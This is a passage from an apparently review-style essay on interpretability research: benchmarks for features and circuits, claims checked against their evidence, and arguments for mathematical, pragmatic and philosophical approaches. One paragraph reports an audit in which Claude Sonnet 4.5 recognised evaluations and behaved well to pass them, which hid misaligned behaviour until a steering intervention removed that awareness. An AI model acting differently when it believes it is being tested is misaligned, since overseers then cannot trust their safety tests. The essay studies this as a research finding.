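The autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, even though autoencoders are meant to provide better units of analysis. This comparison is reasonably fair, since the same procedure selected from both. DAS's lead is less informative, because DAS trains its directions to maximise the score that the benchmark reports. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as an upper bound for methods that learn their features without knowing the algorithm.

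There was little evidence that the models add by carrying the one, though that is an obvious guess about how they do it. Gemma's scores were at chance, and Llama's showed only faint signs of success. Either these models have no carry variable, or they store it in a non-linear form that none of the methods could find. The benchmark can therefore show that a plausible explanation lacks support, but not that it is false.

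Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a workshop competition based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the half on variables. It added a non-linear step to DAS training, in a simple and a more flexible version. On Llama, both versions raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%. However, citing Sutter and colleagues' theorem, Arad and colleagues warn that the alignment map may have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model.

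Two results reduce that worry but don't remove it. The more flexible version did about as well as the simple one, though the extra flexibility should have helped if the map were inventing variables. The simple version also scored only 53% on the carry, no better than ordinary DAS.

### Two measures of a good circuit

The other half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, which are finding the components that help a model do a task and finding every component that affects it. Mueller and colleagues give each goal its own measure. Both start from

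f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the preference for the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes. One measure is the average of f over those sizes, where higher is better. The other is the average distance between f and 1, where 0 is best. If f is 0.5 for half of the sizes and 1.5 for the rest, the average is 1, which looks like a perfect match, but the distance is 0.5.

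The method that performed best overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. Its circuits in GPT-2 had a distance of 0.03 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Arad and colleagues report an average f of 1.85 for the same method and task. Circuits with that average must have a distance of at least 0.85, so the two figures must come from different circuits. Presumably one set keeps only the connections that help, and the other also keeps those that hurt. Researchers who report "the circuit" for a task therefore have to state which goal it was selected for.

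Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit, so that they could check each method's ranking of the connections against it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The gradient methods, which estimate the effect of each connection, scored between 0.71 and 0.81 when they ranked connections. Measuring each effect directly scored 0.28, although it should be more accurate than estimating. Yet direct measurement gave the closest match to GPT-2's behaviour on the same task, with a distance of 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the slow direct method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The two results come from different networks, but they are a reason not to assume that a circuit has the right connections because it matches the network's behaviour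 closely.

### How the four views compare

No comparable benchmark tests the other views of explanation, so the table below draws on individual experiments. A dash means the works discussed so far report no result either way, though other works may have tested the claim.

| | Answers its user's questions | Agrees under interventions | Is the briefest faithful description | Shortens a proof or estimate |
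|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects explanations that looked right | Yes: probes for sentiment did no better on trained BERT than on random copies | Yes: the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of the loss | — | Suggestive: two accounts of group-operation networks gave no useful bound |
| Yields a method or benchmark | LIME and the test against random networks | DAS, causal scrubbing and *MIB* | A criterion and a classification of methods | Compact proofs and estimators for random networks |
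| Makes rivals comparable | In principle, by their error on stated questions | Yes, if all use equally restricted alignment maps | Only in a hand calculation | Yes, by the bound each gives for the same amount of arithmetic |
| Predicts behaviour on new inputs | — | Partly: some alignments still worked with unfamiliar names | — | Proofs cover every input in a stated range |
| Applies to large models | LIME needs only outputs, so size is no barrier in principle | Tested up to 8 billion parameters | — | Not yet: only small or random networks |

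Causal abstraction has the fullest column, but its supporters also built the benchmark. Geiger is a lead author on *MIB*, and half of the benchmark scores methods by his theory's standard. A good score shows that a method meets that standard, but the benchmark doesn't test whether meeting it makes an explanation more useful to someone monitoring or repairing a model.

The view that prefers the shortest description is the newest of the four, and its column is the emptiest because it lacks experiments on trained networks.

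### Whether published claims match their evidence

A theory of causation can also help researchers to word their claims. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of three kinds of causal claim that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
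- Counterfactual: the model answered this particular harmful request, but would have refused it if the activations had been different.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't support a stronger kind. For example, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations doesn't show that replacing those activations would change whether the model refuses.

Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about neural networks when they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to the activations, whereas nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. As Joshi and colleagues point out, she does have to state what else she holds fixed. Claims that a component is necessary, or that no other mechanism would suffice, are harder to verify, and their scoring scheme puts those on the top rung too.

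They ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals to see how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its language. A gap exists when the language is on a higher rung, as when a paper reports a probing result with the verb "encodes" or calls what an intervention found "the circuit". Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap. Most gaps were one rung, but 12.4% of the claims had a gap of two. Gaps were as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

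The 53.5% figure is uncertain. It falls to 47.0% if we ignore gaps that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, also produced the main annotations, with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus again, then repeated the scoring with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and had decided beforehand that it should exceed 0.6. It was 0.66 for the method's rung but only 0.56 for the claim's. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models, and was 42% when Opus repeated its own work.

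The paper isn't consistent about its central example either. Its instructions to annotators put "encodes" on the top rung, but its checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A probing paper that uses the word would have a gap of two rungs under the instructions and none under the checklist. If an ordinary verb can have both readings within one scheme, many of the gaps may be differences in usage rather than overclaiming.

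Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the rate as evidence that findings are unreliable. Several groups had replicated results from one of the papers with exaggerated language. The annotators recorded whether anyone had replicated each claim, but Joshi and colleagues don't report whether claims with a gap replicate less often. If they do, the ladder would help readers judge which results to trust; otherwise, it would mainly be a guide to clearer writing.

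### Whether rigorous mathematics is worth the wait

Becker-Kahn, a mathematician by background, accepts the main complaint against formal work. In *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, he writes that finding correct statements and proofs is much slower than making informal observations worth studying. Engineering practice may also have moved on before a theory is ready. Mathematicians can then end up adding rigour to existing findings or building narrow models of phenomena that others have already observed.

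He thinks the work is still worth doing because interpretability will have to be fast and reliable on large models, and methods built for small models may not achieve that without a general theory. His main analogy is algebraic topology, which studies shapes by attaching algebraic information to them. One of its starting points is the idea that a shape can contain a sphere but not the solid ball inside it. Making such ideas rigorous took a long time and much detail that looks nothing like the original intuition, but it gave mathematicians tools they can apply to shapes they have never seen. If interpretability is similar, its early theorems will look remote from large models, but that won't show that they are on the wrong track.

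His other example is mathematical physics, where physicists describe particles with the representation theory of Lie groups, which is roughly the mathematics of continuous symmetries. Pure mathematicians followed their own questions and made the theory far richer than it would otherwise have been. Becker-Kahn concludes that experienced researchers need to commit to the mathematics of interpretability for many years, and that short grants for beginners are unlikely to produce it.

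He also raises the best objection to this analogy, which is that the natural world physics describes may be unusually well suited to mathematics in a way that a network trained by gradient descent is not. A commenter added that theorists had worked on deep learning for years without significant practical results, and Becker-Kahn replied that he partly shared the concern. Another commenter doubted that researchers need new mathematics, since an influential analysis of transformers had used only existing tensor algebra.

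The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers worked out by hand how small networks do modular addition, and the proofs came later. But Beckers and Halpern published their definition of constructive abstraction in 2018, three years before anyone applied it to neural networks. A stronger example is the theorem about flexible maps, which Sutter and colleagues published in 2025. Later that year, the organisers of the shared task used it to question a record score that they might otherwise have reported as progress.

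### Whether to measure progress on practical tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind decided in 2025 that it had been measuring the wrong things and moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a proxy task, an objective task whose results indicate progress towards a real goal, such as making advanced AI safe. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity for a limited time, provided they test what they find on a proxy task.

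The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to reverse-engineer the model to learn that the tests had stopped working. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

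The best argument for the approach comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team reduced its reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity, but did not know what this implied about understanding a model. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that researchers can easily fool themselves without this kind of feedback. It doesn't claim that more ambitious work is useless or should stop.

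Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the audit of Sonnet, for example, subtracting the vector might have removed only the model's awareness of being tested, or it might also have weakened its general caution. Both would raise the rate of misaligned behaviour, but only in the first case would 8% be a good estimate of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Researchers would need further experiments to tell the two apart, such as measuring whether the same vector changes behaviour on prompts that don't look like tests.

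Both sides cite the failure of the autoencoder classifiers as support. The pragmatists argue that a practical test exposed a weakness that the usual measures had missed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data had not determined which features should generalise, and that a theory of identifiability makes such failures "predictable rather than surprising". The pragmatists have the better claim, because they found the failure by testing, whereas the theoretical account explains it afterwards. Theorists could strengthen their case by using identifiability to predict which classifiers will fail.

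A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more broadly that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact may never attempt the most important discoveries. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Someone replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. These positions are partly compatible because a field can fund both kinds of work, though an individual team has to choose between them.

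### The case for conceptual work

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that some disputes persist because researchers have not settled what they are looking for. The word "feature" sometimes means a part of a network, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Asking which properties a model represents is different from asking which of its parts represent them, and researchers who use one word for both can misunderstand each other.

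Williams and colleagues also criticise the search for a network's one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the only one with real mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Their view is close to the pragmatists', although they would count understanding as a goal in its own right.

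The strongest evidence that the formalisms help is a dispute about lie detection. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes often relied on patterns that correlated with truth in the training data but did not generalise well. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Partly in response, Marks and Tegmark built new data sets and tested whether the directions they found played a causal role. By changing activations along those directions, they could make models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false.

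An argument about the meaning of "belief" thus helped produce a better experiment, but part of the criticism was an ordinary check on new data, which didn't need a philosopher. Williams and colleagues anticipate the objection that interpretability researchers could do the philosophical thinking themselves. They accept that some do it well, but reply that philosophers know the existing literature and can help researchers avoid reinventing it.

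### Evidence that would decide between them

To test whether formal standards add anything to practical ones, researchers could score a large set of explanations in two ways, by success on a proxy task and by a formal test such as IIA. They could then try the explanations on a new task that nobody had seen when choosing them. If the formal scores predicted success on the new task better than the proxy scores alone, Joshi and colleagues would be right that a proxy leaves out something important. If the formal scores added nothing, the pragmatists would have good reason to skip them. *MIB* offers only a partial version of this experiment, since its hidden test for the name task uses unfamiliar names but repeats the same task.

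Mathematical and conceptual work needs a different test, because its benefits may take years to appear and may not show up in any score. One could look for cases where a theorem or distinction changed what researchers did before experimental results made the change necessary. The warning about non-linear maps and the dispute about belief are two candidates. But people tend to remember successes, so a fair count would also include the theorems and distinctions that nobody used.

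Even a favourable count wouldn't settle how much effort to put into theory now. Becker-Kahn describes his proposal as a long-term project that has a chance of succeeding only if powerful AI takes a long time to arrive. Someone who expects it within a few years could agree with all his claims about algebraic topology and still side with the pragmatists.
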